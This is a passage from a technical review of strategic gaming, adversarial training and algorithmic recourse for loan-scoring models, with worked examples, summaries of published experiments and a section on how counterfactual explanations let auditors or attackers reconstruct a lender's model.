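A stable model can still reward gaming. Suppose the loan score predicts a numerical outcome that each unit of income raises by 2 and that accounts do not affect. With κ = 1 and a cost of δ₁² + δ₂², everyone raises income by 1 and accounts by 0.5. Scores rise by 2.5 but outcomes rise by only 2, so the lender finds its predictions 0.5 too high and lowers the constant from −5 to −5.5. This doesn't change the best action, which depends only on the weights, still 2 and 1. The next applicants therefore make the same changes, the new constant stays correct, and everyone keeps adding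 accounts although no one benefits from it.

A lender that knew the diagram could drop accounts from the score. People would then raise only their income, and the predictions would need no correction, but the lender would lose the information about reliability that accounts provide. Knowing the links between features is not enough to stop people from adding accounts to raise their score. If each unit of income brings half a unit of accounts with it, people raise income by 1.25 units instead of 1, but they still deliberately add 0.5 units of accounts because accounts still count toward the score.

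Because the recommended action in this framework is the same for everybody, changing the constant could offset the whole shift. The scores that Avasarala and colleagues study have no constant, so refitting has to change the weights instead.

The experiments tested the procedure on simulated loan applications and on the Default of Credit Card Clients dataset. On the credit card data, full refitting converged within a few rounds for every κ tested. On the simulated data, it failed to converge at κ = 5, 10 and 15. The theory guarantees convergence only up to about κ = 10⁻⁸. The stable model did better than a model that ignored people's responses, and its advantage grew with κ.

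The abstract also states that taking causal structure into account reduces gaming, but the experiments do not test this. They vary the costs of different actions while keeping the causal graph fixed, and no run ignores the graph. On the credit card data, the "outcome" is itself a logistic regression's prediction from the same features, so it cannot show whether changing any of them would affect repayment.

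### Rules that reward improvement

Because the lender chooses the decision rule, several researchers address gaming by designing better rules. The simplest uses only the causes of the outcome to predict it. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give the example of a car insurer that uses a car's safety features and colour to predict the risk of a claim. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted and the true risk, but choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk. If the insurer uses only direct causes of claims, and customers care only about the prediction, no customer can gain by changing something that doesn't affect their risk.

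Using only the causes of the outcome may discard useful information. Kühne and colleagues show that the insurer can also keep certain effects of the outcome that customers cannot manipulate, directly or indirectly. When customers weigh a better prediction against the effort or expense of getting it, this larger set never does worse than the causes alone. When customers have other aims, the causes alone can do better.

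Chen and colleagues keep manipulable features but train the rule to account for how people will respond to it. Their objective adds two penalties, one for wrong decisions after everyone has manipulated as well as they can, and one for people who would still be refused after improving as well as they can. A weight λ sets the balance between them, and with a very large λ the rule would approve everybody. The table compares their method with ordinary training, with dropping the manipulable features, and with training against all changes. "Error" is measured after manipulation, and "improvement" is the share of people with unfavourable outcomes who could be approved by changing improvable features alone.

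| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Dropped features | Against all changes | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | Error | 34.7% | 29.7% | 36.9% | 29.4% |
| | Improvement | 43.7% | 40.8% | 34.6% | 55.5% |
| Adult | Error | 49.2% | 33.6% | 28.6% | 29.0% |
| | Improvement | 26.0% | 61.7% | 31.9% | 52.1% |
| German Credit | Error | 39.3% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 34.2% |
| | Improvement | 31.7% | 34.0% | 29.1% | 53.0% |

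Their method has the lowest or nearly the lowest error on all three tables and a high improvement rate on each, although dropping features gives a higher rate on Adult. But the improvement rate is based on approvals. Nobody observed whether people who changed an "improvable" feature had better outcomes, so the measure depends on the features being labeled correctly. A lender could also train only against changes to gameable features, which is a form of adversarial training.

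A stricter threshold can also encourage improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing. Manipulation costs less, improvement tends to raise the score further, and the result of either is uncertain. Suppose that approval is worth 1, that manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 1 point, with every amount equally likely, and that improvement costs 0.3 and adds 1 to 2 points. Someone who is 0.1 points short expects a net gain of 0.8 from manipulating and 0.7 from improving, so they manipulate. If the lender raises the threshold by 0.3, the same person is 0.4 points short. Their expected net gain from manipulating falls to 0.5, while the gain from improving stays at 0.7, so they improve.

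Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm which anticipates these choices sets stricter thresholds to increase its own profit, and that more people improve as a result. But the stricter threshold also makes some people give up. In the example, someone 1.6 points short would have improved for an expected gain of 0.1, but the stricter threshold leaves them 1.9 points short, and trying is no longer worthwhile. The model also assumes that everyone who chooses improvement becomes qualified, which makes improvement look more effective than it would if some attempts failed.

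### When nobody knows the causal diagram

All these remedies require knowing which features affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues assume the features are already sorted, and cite a 2020 result by Miller, Milli and Hardt that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a nontrivial causal inference problem. Such a rule must put its weight on features that change the outcome, so a lender that found one would have learned which features those are. Avasarala and colleagues assume the diagram is available, and König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rarely available.

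Chen and colleagues' method performed worse when they mislabelled features. On simulated data with a known diagram, its error after people responded was 20.6% with correct labels. When they mislabelled one manipulable feature as improvable, the error rose to 25.3%, and simply dropping the features still labelled manipulable gave a lower error, 10.5%. When they mislabelled an improvable feature as manipulable, the error was 23.6% and the improvement rate fell from 23.5% to 19.8%.

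A diagram can be misleading even for a simple physical device. Kühne and colleagues experimented with a light tunnel, in which sensors measure the light from a controllable source. The partial diagram supplied with it suggested that, for a given setting of the source, the sensors' readings should be independent of each other. Statistical tests rejected this, perhaps because background light reached all the sensors. A method that did not use the diagram, and instead searched for features whose relation to the outcome stayed the same under three conditions, predicted better than one that relied on it. A lender has far less control over its applicants, but it may have data from several regions or years that it could compare in the same way. But a relation that held in past data can still break once applicants start to exploit it.

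The lender can get more direct evidence by recording what it recommended, checking what applicants changed, and comparing their repayment with the model's predictions. If applicants who follow the income advice repay about 73% of the time and those who follow the accounts advice 27%, the difference will show after a few dozen loans of each kind. But people who manage to raise their income may also be more reliable than those who don't, which would make the income advice look more effective than it is. Randomly assigning applicants one of two plausible recommendations would reduce that problem, provided the lender counts everyone who received each recommendation, including those who never acted on it.

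## Training against attacks and what it does to the cost of recourse

A lender can also respond to gaming and false entries by making the model's decisions harder to flip. Adversarial training does this by fitting the model to a version of each training case with the worst small change applied, instead of the original. The largest change allowed is called the training radius, written ε. The drawback is that this training is meant to remove the same small, decision-flipping changes that refused applicants look for when they ask for advice.

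### One number for attack and recourse

As with the tree ensembles, the smallest attack on a refused record and its lowest-cost recourse have the same cost when both use the same cost measure and allow the same changes. So if no change of size ε or less can flip the refusal, every recourse must cost more than ε, as Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) point out in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*.

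Under the ℓ∞ distance, the applicant at (1, 1) needs a change of 2/3. A lender who wants this refusal to withstand changes of up to 0.8 in each feature has to move or tilt the boundary so that the applicant needs a change of more than 0.8. Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten would shrink every score without moving the boundary, so the applicant would still need a change of 2/3.

The identity holds for each refusal separately and doesn't determine the average cost. It also applies only to refusals that are actually robust. No rule with continuous features can make every refusal robust, because some possible records always lie right next to the boundary. Under the loan rule, a refusal withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.5 only if the score is below −1.5. At best, training can put the boundary where there are few training cases.

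If an attacker can lie about every feature and an honest applicant can change only some, the minimum cost of recourse is at least that of the smallest attack. Robustness to changes across all features therefore still rules out low-cost recourse, but robustness to changes in accounts alone sets no minimum cost for recourse through income.

A rise in recourse cost isn't always a loss. The flawed version of the loan rule has a pocket of mistaken approvals that the applicant at (1, 1) can reach by raising accounts by 0.4. If training removes the pocket, the minimum ℓ∞ recourse cost rises from 0.4 to 0.67, but the applicant loses only advice that relied on a model error.

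### The adversarial loss of a linear model

For a linear score, the worst small change has a simple formula. Let y be 1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted, so that y·f(x) is positive when the score has the right sign. Logistic regression minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))).

Now let an attacker change each feature by up to ε. A change δ adds w·δ to the score. The most damaging choice moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that hurts the prediction, which lowers y·f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The loss only ever rises as y·f(x) falls, so the worst-case loss is

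log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖₁)).

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) start their theory from this derivation. The extra term would be ε‖w‖₂ with an ℓ2 limit on the attacker, and ε times the largest absolute weight with an ℓ1 limit.

For the loan rule, ‖w‖₁ = 3. The table shows the loss for a past borrower at (1, 1) who defaulted.

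| ε | Exponent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.127 |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.220 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.693 |

At ε = 2/3, the worst-case change moves the record exactly to the decision boundary, where the loss is log 2. This value of ε equals the record's ℓ∞ recourse cost.

The extra term penalises large weights, and a large enough radius reduces them all to zero. Setting every weight to zero minimises the average adversarial loss exactly when, for every feature, the mean among people who repaid and the mean among people who defaulted differ by no more than 2ε. This is because, starting from zero, a small weight on a feature lowers the loss in proportion to half that difference and raises it in proportion to ε. If the two groups differ by 0.8 in mean income and by 0.4 in mean accounts, training with a radius of 0.4 or more sets both weights to zero, and everyone gets the same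 decision. The lender approves everybody if most past borrowers repaid, but refuses everybody if most defaulted, in which case nobody has any recourse.

A neural network has no such formula. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the record back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. Training then alternates between finding these attacks and adjusting the network to withstand them.

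### What happens with one fixed radius

Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with eight attack radii from 0 to 0.3, where 0 is ordinary training. They used German Credit, Adult and a dataset they call COMPAS. They describe the last as covering 18,876 defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009, which doesn't match the Broward County data usually called COMPAS.

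They searched for recourse with four methods: Wachter's search, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and ROAR. Growing Spheres samples random records in larger and larger spheres around the applicant until the model approves one. ROAR looks for advice that will still work if the model changes.

The ℓ2 cost of recourse rose with the radius on all three tables and was always higher than with ordinary training. The rise was smoothest, and usually largest, with Wachter's search. In a further test on Adult with a radius of 0.3, making the network deeper or wider hardly changed the gap in cost.

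Validity, the share of recommended changes that flip the decision, fell as the radius grew and averaged about zero for radii above 0.2. Krishna and colleagues measured it under what they call resource constraints, so some searches may have stopped before reaching recourse a little farther away. A model that refuses nearly everyone, like the linear rule whose weights have all gone to zero, would also produce validity near zero. Running the searches for longer and reporting how many test cases each model still approves would separate the two explanations. Until then, the result shows that these searches failed, but not that there was no recourse. The cost figures for large radii are also hard to interpret, because a changed record that the model still refuses isn't recourse.

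The study's theorems add little to this. They bound the difference in the cost of recourse between ordinary and adversarial training in both directions, so they are consistent with either a lower or a higher cost under adversarial training. The formula for linear models also repeats the factor that Pawelczyk and colleagues dropped in their preprint, which makes the bound shrink to zero with λ even though the real difference in cost does not.

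The theorem on validity gives a condition under which ordinary training should do at least as well, but its proof loosens the inequality it needs to establish, so a case can meet the condition without the conclusion being true. The evidence that training against attacks raises the cost of recourse comes from the experiments and, for refusals that really are robust, from the identity.

### Radii that adapt to each case

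Training with a single radius treats a borrower who barely defaulted like one who never came close to repaying. Hardy and colleagues tested two methods that let the radius vary. In adaptive adversarial training, each training case has its own radius, which grows by a fixed step after an attack fails and shrinks after one succeeds. Max-margin training pushes the boundary away from correctly classified cases until they are a set distance from it, and uses an ordinary loss for misclassified cases.

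This example keeps the loan rule fixed and changes the adaptive radius in steps of 0.1. A defaulter at (1, 1) is 0.67 from the boundary in ℓ∞ distance, so attacks fail up to a radius of 0.6 and succeed at 0.7, and the radius eventually alternates between those values. A defaulter at (1.8, 1.2) scores −0.2 and is 0.07 from the boundary, so an attack of size 0.1 succeeds and the radius shrinks to zero. Training with a fixed radius of 0.3 would keep pushing the boundary away from the second defaulter, which would also move approval further from applicants with similar records.

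Hardy and colleagues ran their experiments on the Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets, without the categorical features. On each dataset they trained seven neural networks: one with ordinary training, one with adaptive radii, one with max-margin training and four with fixed radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They then used Wachter's search, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres to look for recourse for 1,000 refused test cases per network.

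| Training | Recourse cost | Resistance to attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | Highest | Strongest within the radius, then falls off sharply | Lower on Adult and HELOC as the radius grows |
| Adaptive radii | Lower than with fixed radii | Falls off more gradually | Similar to a fixed radius of 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Max-margin | Close to ordinary training | More moderate, but steady across attack sizes | Close to ordinary training |

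Max-margin training also kept about as many very low-cost options (those needing a change of less than 0.05 in any feature) as ordinary training did. The study's title claims that adaptive training doesn't raise recourse costs, and the results for the max-margin networks come closest to supporting that.

Hardy and colleagues call the max-margin result unintuitive, and it does seem to conflict with the identity. If more refusals withstand attacks of a given size, the lowest-cost recourse for those people must cost more than that size. One possible explanation is that the attack test covers approved cases as well as refused ones, and a gain among approved cases needn't raise the cost of recourse. The cost may also have risen for refused cases, but only slightly compared with the average, or the recourse searches, which don't guarantee the lowest-cost answer, may have missed the rise. Reporting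 attack success separately for refused and approved cases would help to decide between these explanations.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that training with a fixed radius raises the cost of recourse for neural networks, since two groups found the increase on datasets that overlap only in Adult. The size of the increase depends on the training method, so a lender can't assume that a given level of robustness always raises the cost by the same amount. Both studies measured cost as ℓ2 distance, and neither included tree ensembles, which many lenders use. Nobody seems to have directly repeated either measurement since.

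### Whether the more expensive advice is better

The higher cost of recourse might be justified if adversarial training mainly removed advice that exploited model errors, but the evidence for this is modest. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that adversarial training seems to slightly raise the share of recommendations that aren't adversarial examples. It also reports that more accurate models produced less adversarial advice. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy, which could offset some of the gain.

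Hardy and colleagues measured how far each recommended record was from real cases in the approved class. With Growing Spheres, both adaptive methods produced records closer to those cases than fixed-radius training did. So the recommendations from fixed-radius training, which had a higher recourse cost, were also worse on this measure.

The bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024, Delft) compared ordinary networks with networks trained against weak, medium and strong attacks. On a table of California house prices, records at the decision boundary were more plausible for the adversarially trained networks, but records further inside the target class were not. On images of handwritten digits, the records further inside the class were more plausible. Senthilkumar suggests that, in tables, adversarial training may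 pull the region that the network scores as most typical of a class away from the real data. If so, a lender that adds a safety margin to its advice, which moves the suggested record further inside the class, could lose some of the gain in plausibility.

### Using counterfactuals during training

A lender could instead train the model so that its counterfactuals are good ones. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, run a counterfactual search on a sample of the training cases in every round of training and use the results in two ways. When a search reaches the target class, they penalise the model if it rates the finished counterfactual as more typical of that class than a real record from it. They also save the unfinished counterfactual from the last point in the search where no feature has changed by more than ε. They train the model to keep giving this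 record its original label, so the record serves as an adversarial example. This takes almost no extra computation because the search has already produced the record.

The method doesn't penalize the model for mismatches in features that people can't change. If the applicant can't change accounts, for example, the training copies the counterfactual's value for accounts into the real approved record before comparing the two. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear model trained like this relies less on the feature protected this way, relative to the others. Recourse through the remaining features should then require smaller changes.

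The experiments compared the method with ordinary training on nine data sets, four of them real tables, and protected age in those four. The costs are ℓ1 distances, measured only for searches that succeeded.

| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in recourse cost | Successful searches, ordinary training | Successful searches, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No clear change | No clear change | 99% | 70% |
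| California Housing | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | −10% | +18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 97% |

When Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the models by changing each feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of ordinary models sometimes fell almost to zero, while models with counterfactual training remained much more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered records stayed about the same, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it dropped substantially.

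The two tables with large falls in cost don't contradict the identity, because the search for attacks could change age and the search for recourse could not. A model that relies less on age can be harder to attack and still have a lower cost of recourse through other features.

This explanation doesn't fit both credit tables, though. On Default of Credit Card Clients, the model stopped using age, yet the cost of recourse rose. On Give Me Some Credit, the model's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, yet the cost of recourse fell sharply. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the first result reflects the cost of more plausible records. For the second, they suggest that the data may violate the theorem's assumptions, other parts of the training may outweigh the protection, or their measure of sensitivity may not suit this table. The model's loss of accuracy on this table is another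 reason for caution, since a model can lower the cost of recourse by approving people it should refuse.

On the Default of Credit Card Clients dataset, about a quarter of the searches found nothing, and the cost comparison leaves those people out. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches can find more answers and that an approved record may be too costly to reach in practice. Both points are fair, but an applicant who receives no advice is still worse off than the average cost suggests.

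### Guarding only the features that people can fake

The trade-off is avoidable when attackers and honest applicants use different features. The following illustration is constructed, not the result of training on data. Suppose the lender checks income against payslips but can't check accounts, and trains only against changes to accounts. If an attacker can change feature i by up to εᵢ, the extra term in the adversarial loss becomes the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|. With a radius of zero for income, the training penalises only the weight on accounts, and the rule might become

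f = 2·income + 0.2·accounts − 4.2.

The applicant at (1, 1) still scores 2 + 0.2 − 4.2 = −2.

| Route to approval from (1, 1) | Cost under the original rule | Cost under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts only | 2 | 10 |
| Both, smallest ℓ2 change | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Both, smallest ℓ∞ change | 0.67 | 0.91 |

An applicant who would have invented two accounts now has to invent ten, while one who honestly raises their income needs the same increase as before. The cost of recourse that combines income and accounts rises because accounts now contribute little.

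Under the new rule, the lender makes the same decisions as before about everyone who has one account. But it refuses a reliable person with an income of 1.2 and three accounts, whom it approved under the old rule, because it now makes less use of accounts as a sign of reliability. It also depends entirely on its payslip checks, because anyone who can get a false income past them needs to claim only one extra unit to be approved.

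Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, train models in a similar way, but to favour features that people can act on. Their training penalizes reliance on unactionable features and scores that curve sharply near the training data. Recourse generally cost about the same as with ordinary training or less, and accuracy fell by at most 3% on two of the five data sets and not at all on the others. But actionable features can be gameable. Anyone can open accounts, so a lender who uses this penalty for the loan rule has no protection against applicants who open accounts to game it, unless the lender also sorts the features by their effect on repayment.

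### Advice that survives errors and updates

Recourse that requires the smallest change puts the applicant on the decision boundary, where any slip leads to refusal. Suppose the lender tells the applicant at (1, 1) to raise income by 1. A year later the applicant has done so, but accounts have fallen from 1 to 0.9. The score is now 4 + 0.9 − 5 = −0.1, so the lender refuses again.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If bigger changes cost more, and anyone who can make a change can also make part of it, then an arbitrarily small error in the applicant's features can make the lowest-cost recourse fail. In their experiments, errors of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough.

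For a linear rule, advice can withstand errors if it aims for a score above the threshold. If the errors have an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the applicant has to reach a score of ε‖w‖₂ instead of 0. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 2.24 = 0.22, so the applicant must raise income by 1.11. If each feature can be off by 0.1, the target is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the increase is 1.15. Any search can produce robust advice by using the higher threshold. For neural networks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues search for the worst error at each step. This worked well for small errors but left some advice fragile when ε was 0.1 or more.

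The margin adds the same amount to the change everyone needs to make, so the proportional increase is largest for people close to approval. Someone who would otherwise need to raise income by 1 needs to raise it by 1.11, which is 11% more. Someone only 0.2 points short needs to raise it by 0.21 instead of 0.1, more than double.

Errors in features that the applicant can't change also add to the margin. Reducing the weight on accounts to 0.2, as in the constructed rule, lowers the extra cost for the applicant at (1, 1) from 11% to 10%. The reduction would be larger for a model with many features that the applicant can't change.

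Robust recourse needs a record on the approved side of the boundary that stays approved, whereas training against attacks on refused cases tries to preserve refusals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that robust recourse can't exist unless the model robustly approves at least one record, so some robustness in the model helps. But an applicant facing an adversarially trained model may have to make larger changes to reach the boundary, and then further changes to go beyond it.

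Lenders also update their models. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which chooses the record that does best under the worst model within some distance of the present one. Suppose an update can change each weight and the constant by up to 0.1. The worst one for the applicant is

1.9·income + 0.9·accounts − 5.1.

The record (2, 1) scores 3.8 + 0.9 − 5.1 = −0.4 under this rule. The applicant would need to raise their income by 1.21, to 2.21. In the ROAR experiments, advice from every method failed more often when the data shifted more. ROAR's advice failed much less often than the others', and advice from Wachter's search failed often even after small shifts.

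*RoCourseNet* (2022) trains the model and an advice generator together against the worst-case shift in the training data, and reports that over 96% of its advice remained valid on three real data sets. *ElliCE* (2026) considers all the models that predict nearly as well as the lender's, and proves for linear models that the smallest change that would get an applicant approved by all of them becomes strictly larger as that set of models grows.

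Planning for the worst update can require more change from the applicant than necessary if the lender already has some idea of how it will update its model. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) adds a prediction of the future model, which may be wrong. Suppose the lender expects to keep its weights and tighten the constant to −5.1. If the advice is based on that prediction, the applicant needs to raise income by 1.05, but if the worst update happens instead, the applicant scores −0.31 and is rejected. Advice based on the worst case requires an increase of 1.21, which is 0.16 more than needed if the prediction was right.

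| What the advice must survive | Rise in income | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | – |
| The predicted update | 1.05 | 5% |
| Feature errors with ℓ2 length up to 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| Errors of up to 0.1 in each feature | 1.15 | 15% |
| Any update of up to 0.1 in each weight and the constant | 1.21 | 21% |

Their method minimises a weighted average of the two kinds of regret: how much worse the advice does than the best worst-case advice, and how much worse it does than the best advice for the predicted model. For logistic regression and similar models, it is guaranteed to find the best answer at both extremes of the weighting, while ROAR's gradient search is not. In tests on synthetic data, German Credit and loans to small businesses, giving up a little worst-case protection often made recourse much less costly when the prediction was right. Cost could rise steeply as the share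 of advice that survived approached 100%, so a lender that insists on certainty may ask far more of applicants than one that accepts an occasional failure.

In all these methods, the applicant makes the extra effort needed for the margin. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that this leaves the developer free to pick any model from the set while individuals bear the whole burden of keeping their advice valid. A lender could share that burden by choosing, among model updates that predict about equally well, one that approves the people who followed its earlier advice. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) lets users choose the confidence level of their advice, so an applicant could decide how much extra effort a safer approval is worth.

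### Choosing a training radius

The right radius depends on what people can fake and what the lender checks, so it can't come from a benchmark. A lender can choose it in this order:

1. Sort the features by whether the lender verifies them and whether changing them affects repayment. In the loan example, income passes on both counts and accounts on neither.
2. For each feature that fails, estimate the largest false or useless change that would get through. If applicants could plausibly claim two extra accounts, the radius for accounts is 2. Use a radius of zero, or one that covers only honest errors, for verified features that affect repayment.
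3. Train an ordinary model first. Record its accuracy, its approval rate and the cost of recourse through the features that the lender would recommend changing.
4. Train again with several radii between zero and the estimates from step 2, and include a max-margin version if the model is a neural network. Record the same figures each time, along with attack success for refused and approved cases separately.
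5. Give the recourse searches enough time to succeed, or use an exact solver. If they still fail, check whether the model is refusing nearly everyone.
6. Choose the smallest radius that stops the attacks from step 2 often enough. If honest recourse has become much more expensive, try verifying another feature before accepting that cost. A larger radius also tends to make the model smoother, and smoother models can be easier to copy.
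7. Only then set the safety margin for advice, based on how much applicants' features drift and how much past updates moved the boundary. Measure the total cost again with the margin included, especially for people who were close to approval.

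## Measuring how much of the model the explanations reveal

A counterfactual explanation gives its recipient a record close to the decision boundary, and someone who collects enough of these records can work out where the rest of the boundary lies. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Its success is usually measured by fidelity, the share of cases on which the copy and the original make the same decision. An attacker can use a good copy to search, unseen by the lender, for false entries that would win approval. An auditor therefore needs to know how many explanations it takes to build a good copy, and also what someone could learn from the explanations about past borrowers.

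### One explanation can give away a linear rule

Suppose the lender gives the applicant at (1, 1) the ℓ2-closest approved record, (1.8, 1.4). The change of (0.8, 0.4) points in the direction of the weights, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. The new record lies on the boundary, and 2 × 1.8 + 1.4 = 5, so the applicant can work out the whole rule, which is to approve anyone for whom 2·income + accounts is at least 5.

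*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such explanation is enough to recover a linear rule with any number of features. The result also covers logistic regression, and every distance measure that, like ℓ2, is differentiable at every nonzero change.

The ℓ1 distance reveals less. The closest record is then (2, 1), which is also on the boundary, but the change of (1, 0) shows only that income has at least as much weight as accounts. A lender who required an income of at least 2 and ignored accounts would have given the same explanation, and so would one who required income + accounts to be at least 3. A second explanation is enough to determine the boundary. An applicant at (1, 2) is 1 point short and receives (1.5, 2), and the only line through (2, 1) and (1.5, 2) is 2·income + accounts = 5.

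For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, Otto and colleagues prove that an attacker who chooses the queries needs at most one more explanation than there are features. For a rule with 23 features, that is at most 24 explanations instead of one. They conclude that the distance measure significantly affects security. The relative increase is large, but 24 explanations is still a small number.

The applicant would also receive (2, 1) if the lender kept accounts fixed. Someone can therefore learn the weight of a feature left out of the advice by comparing two applicants with different values of that feature.

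To use a single explanation, the attacker must know how the lender measures distance. Suppose the lender divides each change in accounts by 2 before computing the ℓ2 distance. The advice becomes (0.5, 1), and an attacker who assumed plain ℓ2 would infer weights of 1 and 2, the reverse of the true weights. Two explanations from different starting points avoid the problem here, because they give two points on the boundary however the lender measures distance.

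A safety margin also misleads the attacker at first. If the lender aims for a score of 0.5, the applicant receives (2, 1.5) and infers the right weights but a threshold of 5.5 instead of 5. An attacker who knows the margin can subtract it. Otto and colleagues assume the attacker knows the margin, and find that robust advice roughly doubles the number of queries because the attacker also needs a plain decision for each explanation.

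### Training a copy of a neural network

An attacker needs more explanations to copy a curved boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, ran the first extraction study based on counterfactuals. Their attacker submits a batch of records and collects the decision and counterfactual for each. The attacker then trains a new neural network on the records and the counterfactuals together, labeling each counterfactual with the opposite decision from its original record.

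Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on networks trained on Adult, COMPAS and Default of Credit Card Clients. With real records from the same population, 250 queries gave a fidelity of about 92%, 90% and 98%, respectively. On Adult, 1,000 queries gave 94% to 95%, or about 93% if the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed separately. An attacker who made up records without this knowledge reached only 84% to 86%. Knowing the original network's architecture hardly helped, but receiving several varied counterfactuals per query did, so offering applicants more choice also reveals more of the model.

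For comparison, the researchers trained copies on thousands of decisions without explanations. These copies had a fidelity of 81% on Adult and 89% on the credit card data. But their accuracy on the true labels was 76% and 78%, almost exactly what a model would get by always predicting the more common label, so they had probably learned to do little else. The comparison therefore overstates how much the explanations add. Fidelity figures also need a baseline, because a copy that never predicts default may agree with this credit card model almost 90% of the time.

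Treating counterfactuals as ordinary records causes a problem that *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) calls decision boundary shift. A network tends to put its boundary midway between the two classes. Given (1, 1) as a refusal and (1.8, 1.4) as an approval, it would put the boundary through (1.4, 1.2), where 2·income + accounts is only 4. The copy would then approve an applicant at (1.5, 1.2), whom the lender refuses.

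Wang and colleagues correct the shift by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. Suppose the lender's search always goes 0.5 points past the boundary. The first answer is (2, 1.5), with a score of 0.5, and the second is (1.6, 1.3), with a score of −0.5. Their midpoint, (1.8, 1.4), is on the boundary. For a linear model under ℓ2, one such pair gives a perfect copy even if the attacker doesn't know the margin. In tests on neural networks, including ones trained on Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, the method had the highest fidelity with few queries, and its lead shrank as the number of queries grew.

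This attack needs explanations of approvals, which few customers ask for. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) use only explanations of refusals. They train the copy with a penalty for giving a counterfactual less than a 50% chance of approval. Above 50% there is no penalty, so nothing pushes the copy's boundary away from the counterfactuals towards the refused records. The table shows average fidelity after 400 queries on test records from the data and on records drawn evenly from the full range of feature values.

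| Data | Ordinary training, test records | With the new penalty, test records | Ordinary training, even spread | With the new penalty, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

These figures are better evidence than the earlier ones because the two classes were about equally common, so a copy that gave everyone the same decision would have done badly. Copies with a different architecture from the original's still reached 94% to 97% on test records. However, the attacker had real people's records to submit, and the original networks were small.

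Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, report better results with fewer queries. Their method summarises each class by a typical distribution of records and assigns each new case to the class with the closer summary. With 300 queries, it reached 93% to 94% fidelity on the same four tables, compared with 87% to 90% for Dissanayake and Dutta's method. But the models they copied were logistic regressions, and simple algebra can copy these perfectly from one exact ℓ2 explanation or a few dozen ℓ1 explanations, so it makes sense for an auditor of a linear model to try the algebra before training anything.

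### How fast the error shrinks

Dissanayake and Dutta also studied how a copy's error depends on the number of explanations. The line from a refused record to its ℓ2-closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, even if the boundary is curved. The attacker can therefore use each explanation to find a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved records form a convex region (one with no dents), that region lies on one side of every such surface, and the attacker can enclose it in a shape with flat sides.

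Suppose the lender approves records inside a circle of radius 1, whose area is 3.14. Eight evenly spaced tangents enclose an area of 3.31, which is 0.17 too much, and sixteen enclose 3.18, which is 0.04 too much. Doubling the number of explanations cuts the error to about a quarter.

In general, for n random queries, d features and a smoothly curved convex boundary, the expected error shrinks in proportion to

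n^(−2/(d−1)).

With two features, this is n^(−2), as in the circle. With the 10 features that Dissanayake and Dutta used from HELOC, it is n^(−2/9), so halving the error takes about 23 times as many queries. With 23 features, halving the error takes 2,048 times as many.

In the experiments, the error fell faster than this rate. One likely reason is that the attacks on real data used a trained network as well as tangents. The network fills in the boundary between known points and also learns from the plain decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell faster in a test on spherical boundaries that used only tangents. The formula describes what happens as n becomes very large, and a few hundred queries may be too few for it to apply.

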